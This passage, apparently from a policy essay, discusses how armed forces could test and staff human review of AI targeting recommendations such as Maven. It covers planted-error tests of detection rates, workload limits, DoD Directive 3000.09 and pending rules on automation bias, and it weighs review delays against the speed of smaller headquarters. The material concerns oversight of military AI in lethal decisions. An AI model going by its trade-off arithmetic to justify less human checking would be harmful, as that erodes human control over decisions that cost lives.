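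Planted errors could help to settle the dispute over Maven, and they could also show whether a proposed crew is large enough. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The armed force should decide how many missed errors it will tolerate before it tests the crew, or it may choose whatever standard the smaller crew can meet. Suppose 2 per cent of 1,000 daily recommendations are wrong. A staff that catches 90 per cent of those errors misses two a day, while one that catches 70 per cent misses six.

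Such tests have to be large. If a crew catches 45 of 50 planted errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of errors, a crew would have to catch 59 out of 59. If 2 per cent of cases contain errors, that means reviewing nearly 3,000 recommendations, which would take about 177 staff-hours at 3.6 minutes each. Testers could save time by planting errors in a larger share of cases, but people find common errors more easily than rare ones, so the test would overstate the crew's detection rate.

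The test should also count correct recommendations that the crew rejects, since a crew that refused everything would catch every error. It should cover the end of a long watch and sudden bursts of work. It should use several crews, because one may be unusually good. The planted errors should include outdated records and missing warnings as well as wrong labels. If testers plant errors during real operations, they need a reliable way to withdraw a false target before anyone can fire at it.

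Passing the test would mean little if commanders later doubled the work. A limit on recommendations per reviewer would keep conditions close to those in the test. Under a similar limit in US laboratories, people who screen cervical smears by hand may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes for each.

An armed force could set a similar limit for targeting, based on the checking time that its tests show to be necessary. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* cites a guideline that people should be occupied for no more than 70 to 80 per cent of their time. If a proper check takes five minutes and reviewers are busy 75 per cent of the time, each can handle nine recommendations an hour. The force also has to decide in advance whether a tenth would wait, go to another reviewer or lapse. Otherwise,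 a commander under pressure will be tempted to ignore the limit.

A reserve can handle the extra work without keeping everyone at a console. In the earlier queue example, a second operator sharing the list reduced the average wait from 8 minutes to about 23 seconds. The second operator could do other work until needed, but must be able to arrive and understand the situation before the peak has passed. Several units could share a reserve, but a test of this arrangement should include a large attack that makes them all busy at once.

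### What military rules require

The main US policy on human judgement in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), it is meant to preserve "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) writes that its procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow for termination. The directive does not set a minimum number of operators or a minimum review time.

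The directive also covers weapons, not decision aids in general. It classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Maven recommends targets to people who then choose a weapon, so it does not fit neatly into these categories. A House version of the annual defence bill would address this gap by requiring guidelines for AI that supports target development or recommends engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

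The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December.

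Congress may put some of the requirements into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would require human judgement but does not specify what that judgement would involve. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, which could help show whether crews are catching errors.

International texts mention automation bias directly. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. One provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". In May 2025, a draft from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much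 as possible, automation bias". Neither passage specifies a number of people or an amount of time.

A rule could require each armed force to set a crew size and a workload limit for each system, and to justify both with tests. Without such a requirement, a force could halve its crew and still claim that the remaining people exercise appropriate judgement. The rule should avoid a universal number because thirty minutes, for example, would be far too long for a missile defence crew and might be too short for a planned strike in a city.

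### The case for speed and smaller staffs

Slower review can also lead to deaths. A missile crew may be killed while waiting for a second opinion, and a mobile launcher may fire or drive away while analysts check a photograph. Rejecting a correct warning can do as much harm as accepting a false one.

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) adds that requiring human control can increase the risk of accidents. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the best angle for leaving the deck, and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely.

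The catapult example is a good argument against assuming that a human decision is always safer, but it applies less well to choosing targets. A launch follows well-understood physical laws, and engineers can test the software on thousands of similar launches. CSET warns that predictions about human behaviour lack models and data of that quality. Software that calculates a missile's path accurately may still be wrong about who is inside a building.

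The value of another minute of review therefore depends on the target. Suppose the minute would prevent one wrong strike for every 200 targets reviewed, and each wrong strike would kill ten civilians. It would then save an average of 0.05 lives per target. If the delay created a 1 in 1,000 chance that a launcher would fire and kill 20 people, it would cause an average of 0.02 deaths, so the check would be worthwhile. If the chance were 1 in 100, the average would be 0.2 deaths and waiting would do more harm than good. The extra minute is usually worthwhile for a fixed building but not for an incoming missile.

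Smaller headquarters have military advantages beyond saving money. A command post with 20 people needs fewer vehicles and radios than one with hundreds, so it is harder to find and easier to move. If the enemy hits it, fewer people die. It may also make decisions faster because information passes through fewer people. Kahn argues that AI can take over technical details and leave people more time for larger questions, including whether an attack complies with the laws of war.

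Most targeting could include a careful check and still keep much of this speed advantage. Kahn and colleagues credit Maven with helping the 18th Airborne Corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. If that reduced a ten-hour process to six minutes, adding a 30-minute independent review would bring it to 36 minutes, nearly 17 times as fast as before. An armed force that skipped this review for a building that had stood in the same place for years would need a specific reason, such as an enemy commander who was about to leave.

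The reviewers also don't have to sit in the forward headquarters. Twenty people near the front could run the battle while a separate team in a safer place checked proposed targets against different sources. This would keep the command post small without making its staff the only check. However, the second team would offset some of the reduction in staff. The enemy might also jam the link between the teams, so commanders would need a rule, agreed beforehand, about which targets they could attack without the second team's approval.
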